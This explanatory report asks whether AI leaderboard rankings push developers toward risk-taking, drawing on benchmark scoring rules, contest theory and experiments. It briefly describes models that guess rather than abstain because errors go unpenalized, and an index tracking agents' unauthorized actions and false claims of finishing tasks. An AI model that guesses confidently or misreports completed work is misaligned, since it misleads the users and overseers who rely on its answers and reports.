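# Do Benchmark Rankings Push AI Developers Toward Risk-Seeking Models?

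## How AI leaderboards score and rank models

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on one or more tests. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and a few dozen others, compete for the top places. Two features of that competition could encourage risk-taking. Many tests give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. And if most of the rewards go to the top-ranked developer, one that trails may do better with a risky approach that could put it first than with a safe improvement. These two mechanisms produce different evidence and need different remedies, though people often conflate them.

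### Tests with correct answers

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sort benchmarks by two properties: whether the tasks come from a fixed set or a fresh source, and whether responses are scored against a known answer or by which one people prefer. They wrote that the most common kind has fixed questions and known answers, partly because such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat.

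HLE-Diamond, a current example, has 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, taken from a larger test called Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, asks a model each question once, and a second language model compares the response with the correct answer. Under the accuracy scoring described in the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model that abstains (declines to answer, for example by saying it does not know) therefore gets the same 0 as one that makes a confident error. The prompt also asks the model how confident it is, but its stated confidence does not affect the accuracy score.

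A leaderboard can rank models on one such test or on a composite index, which averages several benchmark scores using fixed weights. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a prominent example, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What earns credit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Rating from rubrics and comparisons with other models' work | 15% |
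| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Share of objectives met; zero after any forbidden side effect | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Meeting every criterion for a task | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Rubric score; zero after any disqualifying fault | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Passing every check on a task | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Passing every check on a task | 15% |
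| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Correct answer | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Correct answers, plus a smaller part for avoiding false ones | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Correct answer | 10% |

Five of the nine tests, which carry half of the total weight, give full credit for success and zero for everything else, so a failed attempt scores the same as no attempt. Each test's weight determines how much a gain on that test raises the index. A model that gains ten percentage points on HLE-Diamond gains one point on the index.

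### Arenas and their ratings

An arena is a leaderboard built from votes between two models' answers to the same prompt, so it needs no answer key. The best-known arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, without the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's votes, lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible do not count toward the rankings. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before the site lists it, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

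Turning votes into ratings takes a statistical model. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each AI model a single strength, written ξ, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

A computer then searches for the strengths under which the recorded votes are most likely. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve on a different scale:

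$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A traditional Elo rating changes after each game, so the order of the games affects it, while a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to all the votes at once. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a similar platform, uses the Bradley-Terry fit for that reason. Only the difference between two Arena ratings is meaningful. The published ratings look like chess ratings because the site rescales them, a step that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls purely cosmetic.

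The gaps between the top models are small. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. Under the Elo formula, Carbon would win 51.0% of decided votes against Argon and 53.6% against Claude Fable 5.2.

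A model's rank is one plus the number of models with a higher score, so even a tiny lead can move a model up a full place. The rank also doesn't show sampling error. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, the release notes for LMArena's ranking software, OpenAI's o3 ranks fourth, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,073 to 1,086 that overlaps the interval of every other model from second place to ninth. The site now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places the confidence intervals allow, but the table still gives each model its own place.

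Not every Arena leaderboard is based on votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a new one in June 2026 for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). It uses signals such as retries and users' disapproval. An Alignment Index followed in October and tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims that a task is finished.

### Why developers care about rank

The most direct evidence comes from developers' release announcements. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark they found in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of those releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark. The researchers conclude that these results serve market positioning more than scientific comparison. They also cite research finding that industry sources tend to lead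 press coverage of AI and that reporters often take companies' claims at face value.

However, the same dataset weakens the case that developers all compete on the same benchmarks. For 63.2% of its 231 benchmarks, only one developer ever cited a result. If a company can choose which benchmarks to report, doing so is an easier way to look like a winner than gambling on the shared ones.

Investors see the rankings too. In the opinion of the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the site's scores had become a basis for evaluating billions of dollars of investment. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), from a weekly note by the Japanese bank, reprints Arena's top 40 as a list of ranks and names. LMArena tells visitors that their votes have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release,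 though it has a commercial reason to think so because it sells evaluations to those developers.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) matched Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the tokens, the small units of text in which the industry measures usage. This is a correlation, and good models would presumably attract both votes and customers even if nobody published a ranking. A 150-point gap is also large by current standards, since the Elo formula implies that the leader would beat a model that far below it about 70% of the time. The finding therefore supports a reward for being near the top, but it doesn't show whether being first brings anything extra. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective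 number of developers on OpenRouter, a count that gives more weight to those with more traffic, grew 2.7-fold, which is hard to reconcile with a winner-take-all market.

The top models' scores have clearly moved closer together, so a small difference in score can now change a model's rank by several places. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between first and tenth place on Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. On the November 2026 table, a tenth-placed model that gained four points would have moved up to sixth.

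### Expected score and variance

Take a test of ten questions with accuracy scoring. A model is certain to get six of them right. On each of the other four, its best guess has a one-in-four chance of being correct. If it abstains on those four, it scores exactly 6. If it guesses, its expected score, the average over many repetitions of the test, is

$$6 + 4 \times 0.25 = 7$$

Variance measures how widely the result can spread around the expected score. It is the average squared distance from that score, and its square root is the standard deviation. A question the model gets right with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and these contributions add up if success on one question does not depend on success on another. Here the variance is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is about 0.87 points.

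If the four hard questions instead all depend on the same fact, the model has a 1 in 4 chance of getting all four right and otherwise gets none. Its expected score is still 7, but it now scores either 10 or 6, and the variance increases from 0.75 to 3. The chance of a perfect score rises from 1 in 256 to 1 in 4. Two strategies with the same expected score can have very different chances of an exceptional result.

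Guessing is less of a gamble on a longer test. In a 1,000-question version of the original example, with 600 certain answers and 400 independent guesses, guessing raises the expected score from 60% to 70% with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, so it is close to a sure gain for the developer. A gamble at the level of the whole model is more like the shared-fact case, where one uncertainty affects many results together. An example would be an untried training method that might raise scores on every test or ruin them.

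### Three meanings of "risk-seeking"

The phrase "risk-seeking model" can refer to any of these:

- **Guessing.** The model answers when it is probably wrong, although it could abstain. The person who relies on the answer bears the risk.
- **Gambling.** The developer prefers a bet with high variance to a safer one, even when the safer bet has an equal or better expected score. The developer bears much of the risk itself, in the form of a failed model.
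- **Cutting safety work.** The developer spends less on testing and safeguards in order to release sooner. The public may bear the risk.

None of these implies the others. A cautious company with no rivals would still end up with a model that guesses if it tuned that model to an accuracy test. A company could also stake everything on an untried method and produce a model that readily answers "I don't know". Whether benchmark rankings encourage risk is a question about models guessing and companies gambling. Cutting safety work is relevant only through experiments on races, in which researchers let participants trade safety for speed and observe what participants do when they are behind.

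Two comparisons could test whether the same developers would build less risk-seeking models if the scoring or the ranking were different. In the first, the leaderboard keeps its ranking but deducts points for wrong answers. If models guess because errors go unpenalized, they should abstain more, while long shots at first place should remain as attractive to developers as before. In the second, wrong answers stay unpenalized, but developers are rewarded for their score instead of their rank. Long shots should then lose their appeal, while models should keep guessing. If models kept guessing under both changes, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in what customers like to read.

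Historical data on the industry cannot easily separate these possibilities. Because competition and model development evolve together, Raman and colleagues do not claim that evaluation caused the patterns they found. Better evidence comes from leaderboards that changed their rules while the same developers were competing, from experiments that vary one rule at a time, and from older contests among people, where economists can observe both the standings and the risks competitors took.

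## Why a contest for first place rewards variance

A rank-order contest rewards competitors according to their finishing position rather than their score. For a developer that cares only about topping a leaderboard, the best strategy is the one most likely to produce the top score, which is not always the one with the highest expected score. Economists have studied this difference since the 1980s, mostly in contests among employees, fund managers and rival firms.

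### Two competitors

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model, and neither knows exactly how its model will score. Each score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around an expected value. The trailing developer's expected score is *d* points below the leader's. The standard deviation of the trailing developer's score is σ₁, and that of the leader's is σ₂.

The trailing developer wins if its score minus the leader's is above zero. If the two scores are independent, this difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is −*d*, and its variance is σ₁² + σ₂², because the variances of independent quantities add up. So

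$$P(\text{trailing developer wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. The table shows what the trailing developer can do about a gap of 3 points when the leader's standard deviation is 1.

| Trailing developer's choice | Expected gap | Its standard deviation | Chance of winning |
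|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 3 | 1 | 2% |
| Make a safe gain of 1 point | 2 | 1 | 8% |
| Make a safe gain of 2 points | 1 | 1 | 24% |
| Try a risky method with the same expected score | 3 | 4 | 23% |
| Try a risky method that costs 2 points on average | 5 | 4 | 11% |

A risky method that raises the standard deviation from 1 to 4 improves the chance of first place about as much as a safe gain of 2 points. Even if it also makes the model 2 points worse on average, it gives a better chance than a safe gain of 1 point. It could lower the average score by up to 5.7 points before the developer would do better by changing nothing.

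This happens because a developer that is well behind has almost nothing to lose. Suppose it knew its own score exactly and only the leader's was uncertain. At 3 points behind, its chance of winning would be about 0.1%. Gaining 2 points would raise that chance to 16%, while losing 2 points would lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points. Economists call a reward convex where a gain raises it more than an equal loss lowers it, as here. Above the leader's expected score, a loss lowers the chance of winning more than an equal gain raises it.

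The leader is on that upper part of the curve, so it prefers low variance. It wins 98% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, but only 77% if it raises its own to 4. If the trailing developer raises its standard deviation to 4 instead, the chance is also 77%, and even removing all of the leader's own uncertainty would add less than one percentage point. Copying the rival works better, because if both developers adopt the same untried method and it helps or hurts both models equally, the gap stays at 3 points and the leader wins.

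More variance improves the trailing developer's odds but never makes it the favorite. As σ₁ grows, the fraction inside Φ approaches zero, so the chance of winning approaches 50% from below.

### Many rivals

When two competitors are equal, *d* is zero and each wins half the time, whatever their variances. With more than two, each has a reason to increase its variance even when all are equal.

Suppose ten developers have the same expected score and a standard deviation of 1, so that each has a 10% chance of finishing first. To finish first, a developer must beat the best of the other nine scores, which is on average about 1.5 points above the expected score, so all ten are in effect trailing.

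If one of them doubles its standard deviation to 2, its chance of first place rises to 24%. At 4, the chance is 36%. As the standard deviation grows without limit, the chance approaches 50%, because the differences among the nine rivals become negligible by comparison and its score lands either above the whole group or below it.

The other nine developers have the same incentive. If all ten move to a standard deviation of 4, each again has a 10% chance of winning, and a developer that stayed at 1 would win less than 1% of the time. If the risky method also lowers the expected score, all ten produce worse models on average and none has a better chance of winning than before.

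The amount of variance is not all that matters, though. In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) studied which gambles would spread through a population if only winners had offspring. In their main model, players meet in random groups, the player with the highest result wins, and the winner's offspring inherit its choice of gamble. The paper's examples include these three options, all with an average result of 1:

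- a certain result of 1;
- a two-in-three chance of 1.5, and otherwise 0;
- a one-in-three chance of 2.5, and otherwise 0.25.

Against a single opponent who takes the certain 1, the gamble on 1.5 wins two times in three, while the gamble on 2.5, which has more variance, wins only one time in three. With only two competitors, the better gamble is the one that usually comes out slightly ahead, because winning by a large margin is worth no more than winning narrowly.

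This changes in large groups. Against nine rivals who all take the certain 1, a gamble on 2.5 still wins one time in three, far more than an equal share of 10%. Dekel and Scotchmer call a choice tail-dominant if it has the better odds of an extremely high result. They proved that in large enough groups, the tail-dominant choice spreads even if it usually ends badly.

Their result is weaker when the whole population competes in one contest, which is closer to how a leaderboard works. With enough players, somebody nearly always gets the best available result, so better odds of reaching it may not help any one type of player much. A gamble reliably spreads in that setting if it can produce results that the safer choice cannot. No such results exist on a benchmark where ordinary methods already score close to 100%, but a harder benchmark leaves room for them.

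Dekel and Scotchmer wrote about the evolution of risk-taking in males, and they called their biological evidence "at best indirect". Their mathematics is still useful for understanding companies, because selection can favor risky methods without anyone intending to gamble. If money and imitators follow whoever finishes first, these methods can become common among developers that never compared their odds.

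### When competitors also choose effort

So far, the competitors have chosen only how much risk to take. Developers also decide how much to spend on improving their models, and the standard economic model of rank-order contests began with that decision. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) wanted to explain, among other things, why executives' salaries may triple on the day they are promoted from vice president to president. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that gives everyone below a reason to work.

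In their model, two workers each produce an output

$$q = \mu + \varepsilon$$

where μ is the worker's investment in skill and ε is luck, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The higher output wins a prize W₁ and the lower one gets W₂. The margin of victory doesn't matter. Each worker invests until the cost of a little more skill, C′(μ), equals what it adds to expected winnings:

$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

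Here *g*(0) is the rate at which extra skill raises the chance of winning when the two contestants are evenly matched. If luck follows a normal distribution, it equals 1/(2σ√π). With σ at 1, an improvement of a tenth of a point raises the chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points. With σ at 4, the same improvement adds only 0.7 percentage points, so effort improves the odds less in a noisier contest.

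An employer can offset this by widening the gap between the prizes. Lazear and Rosen showed that, with the right gap, a tournament leads workers who are indifferent to risk to invest exactly as much as they would if the employer paid them for each unit they produced. But they state in a footnote that workers cannot choose σ. In the working-paper version, Lazear and Rosen (1979) left the case in which workers can choose it "for some other occasion".

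*Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models a contest between two equal players who can choose both the average and the spread of their output. The model has a single equilibrium (a set of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone), in which both take excessive risk and make little effort. Their reason for taking risks differs from a trailing competitor's, because risk leaves each player's chance of winning at one half. But risk also makes effort less effective, which lets both players work less hard. *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players* (Kräkel, 2007) compares this to implicit collusion.

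Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the player with the "most moderate" output. Low risk and high effort can then be an equilibrium, because an extreme result, good or bad, no longer wins and players have no reason to seek one. Hvide suggests that this could help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity. It would be an odd rule for a leaderboard, since people use leaderboards to find the strongest model.

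Hvide's prediction that risk-taking reduces effort depends on the details of the model. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let each player choose an effort level and then add any random element that leaves average output unchanged and keeps output from falling below zero. Earlier models allowed a narrower range of risks. Under these rules, giving the entire prize to the winner produces the most effort for a wide variety of cost functions. Hvide's prediction of high variance holds up better, since Kim and colleagues found that more unequal prizes tend to increase both effort and the variability of results. A leaderboard that rewards only first place might therefore lead developers to work harder and take more risks.

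### Gambles that lose on average

*Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) presents a model in which competitors accept bets they expect to lose, even though they can't see how anyone else is doing. The model's original setting is a casino tournament. Every player starts with the same number of chips and plays a game that usually favors the house. Each player decides privately when to stop, but has to stop after running out of chips. Whoever ends with the most chips wins the prize.

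If every other player stopped immediately, the last player could keep gambling until it was one chip ahead. It would nearly always get there before going broke, and one chip is enough to win. Everyone stopping immediately therefore cannot be an equilibrium, and everyone gambles.

The more players there are, the more extreme the gambling becomes. If two players each start a fair game with 100 chips, then in equilibrium each finishes with an amount that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. With ten players, the range extends to 1,000, and the formula implies that each has a 50% chance of finishing with fewer than 2 chips. The average is 100 in both cases.

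When the game is unfair, players lose more in total if the odds are only slightly bad than if they are terrible, because terrible odds make them stop early. For two equal players, the expected loss peaks at about 9% of the starting stake. The most wasteful gambles in such a contest are therefore the ones that look nearly reasonable, as many untried research ideas would.

Seel and Strack also analyzed a contest in which one player starts behind. The player with fewer chips gambles until it either goes broke or reaches the other's starting amount, then plays as the other does. In a fair game with starting stakes of 60 and 100, it loses everything 40% of the time and wins the contest 30% of the time. It would win just as often by stopping immediately, so gambling doesn't improve its odds. It gambles because the leader's strategy is a best reply only if it does. That is a much weaker motive than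 the jump from 2% to 23% in the two-developer example, where the leader's behavior was fixed.

### When trailing competitors play safe

The standard result is that the trailing player takes risks and the leader avoids them. *Less Risk, More Effort*, by Jacober and Santos-Pinto, traces this result to 1986 work by Stephen Bronars. It can fail when effort is also a factor.

Kräkel considered two players who differ in how much they value winning. They choose their risks, see the total risk, and then choose their efforts. More risk changes each player's chance of winning, which Kräkel calls the likelihood effect, and how hard both players work, which is the effort effect.

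In a lopsided contest, the underdog barely tries, so the favorite can relax too. Added randomness gives the underdog a real chance and makes both work harder. This can leave the underdog worse off, either because the extra effort outweighs the benefit of a better chance or because the favorite's effort rises so much more that the underdog's chance of winning falls. In either case the underdog prefers low risk, and Kräkel describes conditions under which both players choose it.

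If a small developer visibly takes a long shot, a much richer rival could respond by spending more, so the small developer might do better by avoiding the long shot. However, this result depends on the available risk being limited. When Kräkel allowed the players to take unlimited risk, choosing the maximum was always at least as good for the underdog as any alternative. In a numerical example that Kräkel recounts, Hvide also found a more familiar pattern, in which both players gambled when the difference between them was small and only the underdog gambled when it was large.

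Jacober and Santos-Pinto changed the players' beliefs instead. Their two players are equally able, but each overestimates its ability by the same amount. Slightly overconfident players take high risks, as Hvide's players do, while very overconfident players take low risks. In the paper's numerical example, the players can choose a standard deviation of 2 or 4. Both choose 4 if they overestimate themselves by less than about 0.93 points, and both choose 2 if they do so by more than about 0.96.

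Overconfidence can make a competitor cautious, although people usually associate it with recklessness. A player who believes it is well ahead avoids risk to protect its lead, as a real leader would. The two-competitor formula still describes its reasoning, with the gap it perceives in place of the real one. An AI company that is sure it has the best researchers might therefore stay with its existing methods while a table shows it in fifth place, but only if it believes that the table is wrong or will soon change.

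### Do the conditions hold for AI developers?

A developer has the strongest reason to gamble when rewards rise steeply near the top, when it can add variance without giving up much expected score, and when it knows how it ranks against its rivals.

The evidence for steep rewards is thin, since the traffic data from Raman and colleagues do not show that first place earns anything extra. This matters because the benefit of raising variance depends on how many of the ten equal developers are rewarded. If the top five all received the same reward, each developer would have a 50% chance of it, and raising its variance alone would not change that. If the top nine received it, a developer's chance would fall from 90% toward 50% as it raised its variance without limit. A developer in the middle of the field therefore has reason to gamble only if finishing near the top isn't enough to earn the reward.

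Variance that does little harm to a developer's leaderboard score is easier to find, at least in bets that affect the whole model. An untried training method can take months of work and a lot of computing power, but a failure need not lower the developer's score, because it can shelve the failed model and leave its old one in the table. Suppose the old model scores 50 and the new method would also score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the developer lists whichever model scores higher, its expected score is 51.6. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected score is only 50.4.

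That advantage does not depend on rank, since a developer rewarded in proportion to its listed score would want it too. Rewarding scores instead of ranks would therefore remove only part of the appeal of risky research, and a developer's preference for such research does not by itself show that rankings are the cause.

Leaderboards publish the scores of released models, but developers can only guess what their rivals will release next. This uncertainty does not remove the incentive to gamble, because the players in Seel and Strack's model gamble without seeing one another at all. A visible ranking also makes those ahead behave differently from those behind.

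Even that difference may be small when the race is close. Unlike most of these contest models, a leaderboard has no final round. Seel and Strack summarize an exception, a 2007 model by Axel Anderson and Luís Cabral in which two players compete indefinitely, watch each other's progress and can change their level of risk at any time. Both take the risky option until one player's lead passes a threshold, and then the leader switches to the safe one. If a single new method can overturn leads as small as those at the top of Arena, the developers in front have as much reason to take risks as the ones behind them.

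## Whether competitors who fall behind take more risk

Contest theory usually predicts that a trailing competitor will gamble while the leader plays safe. This is hard to test because researchers can usually see results but not intentions. A company that releases a poor AI model may have taken a risk that failed, or it may have made ordinary mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from contests where competitors reveal how much risk they are taking before the outcome is known, and the best-documented of these have little to do with AI.

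### Weightlifting

In international weightlifting, each athlete gets three attempts at the snatch and three at the clean and jerk, and announces a weight before each attempt. The final score is the sum of the athlete's heaviest successful lift of each type. A heavier weight brings a higher score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announced weight directly measures how much risk the athlete intends to take.

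Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analyzed 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. On average, an athlete's best and worst positions within a single competition were 6.4 places apart. This variation let Genakos and Pagliero compare the same athlete's choices at different ranks in the same competition, so differences in talent do not explain their results.

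Athletes in sixth place announced 1.8 kilograms more than they did in first place. For comparison, the average announcement rises by about 3 kilograms from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank below sixth place, and athletes beyond 17th place did not take significantly more or less risk than the leaders.

The formula for two competitors implies a similar pattern. The gamble that gave a competitor trailing by 3 points a 23% chance of winning would give one trailing by 12 points only a 0.2% chance. A competitor that is far behind therefore gains very little from risk unless it can take larger gambles. If AI developers behave like weightlifters, those within reach of the top are the most likely to gamble, rather than the weakest.

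Genakos and Pagliero note that, at realistic success rates, an athlete who disliked risk and cared only about the weight lifted would announce the lighter weight. But medals, sponsorship and fame go mostly to the top three, so an athlete just behind them has a reason to try the heavier one.

Athletes also performed worse when they were leading. The same athlete was at least 10% more likely to lift the announced weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect psychological pressure, since athletes also failed more often at a given weight in more prestigious or closely fought competitions. Final scores alone would not separate this effect from the difference in risk-taking.

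*Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) found a different pattern in amateur bench-press competitions, which offer no prize money. Its data cover a far larger group, including 175,983 lifters in the biggest equipment category. Lifters chose heavier weights under pressure from higher-ranked rivals, as the theory predicts, but also under pressure from lower-ranked rivals, when the theory predicts they would protect their position.

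Lifters trying to overtake a rival failed more often, especially on their third and last attempt, while those defending a position succeeded slightly more often. Men adjusted their weights more than women did, and experienced lifters paid more attention to the rivals above them. When Nishihata and Otani simulated competitions without pressure from rivals, many lifters chose lighter weights and still succeeded less often. For these lifters, competition seems to have improved performance as well as increasing risk.

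### Fund managers

Mutual funds are closer to AI companies in that they compete for customers' money. According to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), new investments tend to flow to the fund with the best relative performance in a calendar year, and the reward rises more steeply toward the top of the rankings.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether fund managers who are trailing at midyear respond by taking more risk. They compared the volatility of returns before and after midyear for 334 growth-oriented funds. In an article for strategy+business, they explain that they treated each year from 1980 through 1991 as a separate tournament, in which a manager who is behind at midyear has little pay to lose by taking more risk.

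Funds that were behind at midyear increased their volatility more in the second half of the year than funds that were ahead, though both groups became riskier. Genakos and Pagliero write that Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison reported similar behavior in 1997.

Later evidence is mixed. Researchers compared each fund's actual returns with what it would have earned if it had left its portfolio alone. Leading and trailing funds differed about as much in the untouched portfolios, so managers' trades seem to have contributed little to the difference. In another set of funds, the trailing funds raised their risk more from 1990 to 1996, but from 1997 to 2003 the leaders raised theirs and stayed ahead.

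Theoretical predictions for funds are also mixed. If managers can't bet on falling prices, a model of rational competition can predict that the midyear leader will choose the more volatile portfolio. And a trailing manager worried about being fired may copy the market index to avoid slipping further behind. An AI company that needs to raise money soon could be cautious for the same reason, since it might lose its investors as well as its rank if a long shot failed.

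### Experiments and team contests

In the laboratory, researchers can set the rewards and record how much risk each person chooses. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, had 237 people in Copenhagen compete in groups of three. Each participant could pay to raise their average result, widen the range of luck around it, or both. The range started at 50 points in either direction.

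When the winner took the whole prize, participants widened the range of luck by an average of 5.5 points, to about 55.5 points in either direction. Under three other prize schemes, which also paid second place more than last, they widened it by 3.8 to 4.8 points, to about 54. The differences between winner-take-all and the other schemes are statistically significant but small. Theory had predicted an increase of 10 points under winner-take-all and none under the other schemes.

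The people who spent most on improving their average result also tended to spend most on risk. We would expect the opposite from Hvide's model, in which risk-taking reduces effort. If AI developers behave like these people, those who invest most might also take the most risk.

Participants in this experiment started every round level, so it doesn't show how people react to falling behind. Andersson and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Vandegrift and Brown that comes closer to testing this. After several rounds of a two-person prediction contest, participants could switch to a higher-variance strategy, and those who had been losing were especially likely to do so. But people do not reliably choose the risky strategy even when it is the right one. In a 2010 experiment by Petra Nieken, about half of the participants were still not choosing high variance after 27 rounds, although in theory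 all of them should have been.

Contests between organizations provide weaker support. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017), in *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, studied professional teams that met twice. One team had an advantage in the first game and the other had it in the second. In the soccer contests they used, the order was random and therefore unrelated to which team was better. The team with the advantage in the second game was more likely to be behind after the first, and in theory it should have taken more risks in the second. The results did not support this prediction.

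Genakos and Pagliero cite Grund and Gürtler, who found that soccer teams that are losing a match are more likely to make risky substitutions. Both findings can be true, because a coach can respond to a losing score by sending on an attacker without measurably affecting the outcome of a two-game contest.

### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked what people do when moving faster means taking more risk. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies racing toward "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Between rounds, they could see both companies' latest choices, progress and accumulated risk.

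Each round also paid a small amount, in units worth £0.02:

| Player's choice | Payment if the rival chose Safe | Payment if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company that had moved furthest won 100 units, or the two companies split the prize if they tied.

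A winning or tied player could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{rounds in which the player chose Unsafe}}{\text{all rounds}}$$

where the maximum risk, *p*max, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

Under these rules, a little Unsafe development is tempting. If the race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, each earns 9 units plus half of the prize, for a total of 59. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of losing those units, so the player can expect about 99. But if both players choose Unsafe every round at that maximum, each can expect only 6.8.

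An Unsafe move always adds 1.5 steps, and its danger is a later penalty, so it differs from the long shots that contest theory describes. The experiment therefore measures how willing people are to cut safety work for speed. It is weaker evidence about whether they would bet on an untried method that might leave them further behind.

#### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were nearly identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

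They added the group with a 10% maximum later, after participants had not behaved as the original model predicted. People in that group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than people in the other two groups. So participants responded to risk, but not to the difference between a large risk and a very large one.

#### The evidence on falling behind

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice while the others stay constant.

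In the most detailed version of the analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. Each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048, meaning that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 5% of the time). It was not significant (*p* = 0.113) in an otherwise identical version that left out the player's first move of the game.

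This effect applies to only one of four situations. For each situation, adding up the published coefficients gives the change in the log odds of choosing Unsafe associated with being one step further ahead. A negative number means that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often.

| Choices in the previous round | First move included | First move left out |
|---|---|---|
| Both players Safe | −0.296 | −0.238 |
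| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +0.210 |
| Both players Unsafe | +0.205 | +0.249 |

When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe play. In a simpler version with a single effect for all four situations, being ahead was also associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but that result was not significant at the 5% level.

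Part of this reversal is probably an artifact of the rules. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so players who prefer Unsafe tend to lead. That preference could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to put some players ahead or behind at random.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. After a player chose Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 83% (*p* = 0.002), and the result was similar without the first move (*p* = 0.001). But neither the rival's last move (*p* = 0.057) nor the player's position (*p* = 0.064) was significant at the 5% level in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows for differences between pairs.

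They also built a simulation with four simple strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival, or start Unsafe and then copy the rival. It reproduced the broad differences between the three risk groups. The results suggest that copying alone could produce much of the behavior. However, none of the strategies considers the player's position, so the simulation provides no separate evidence that falling behind matters.

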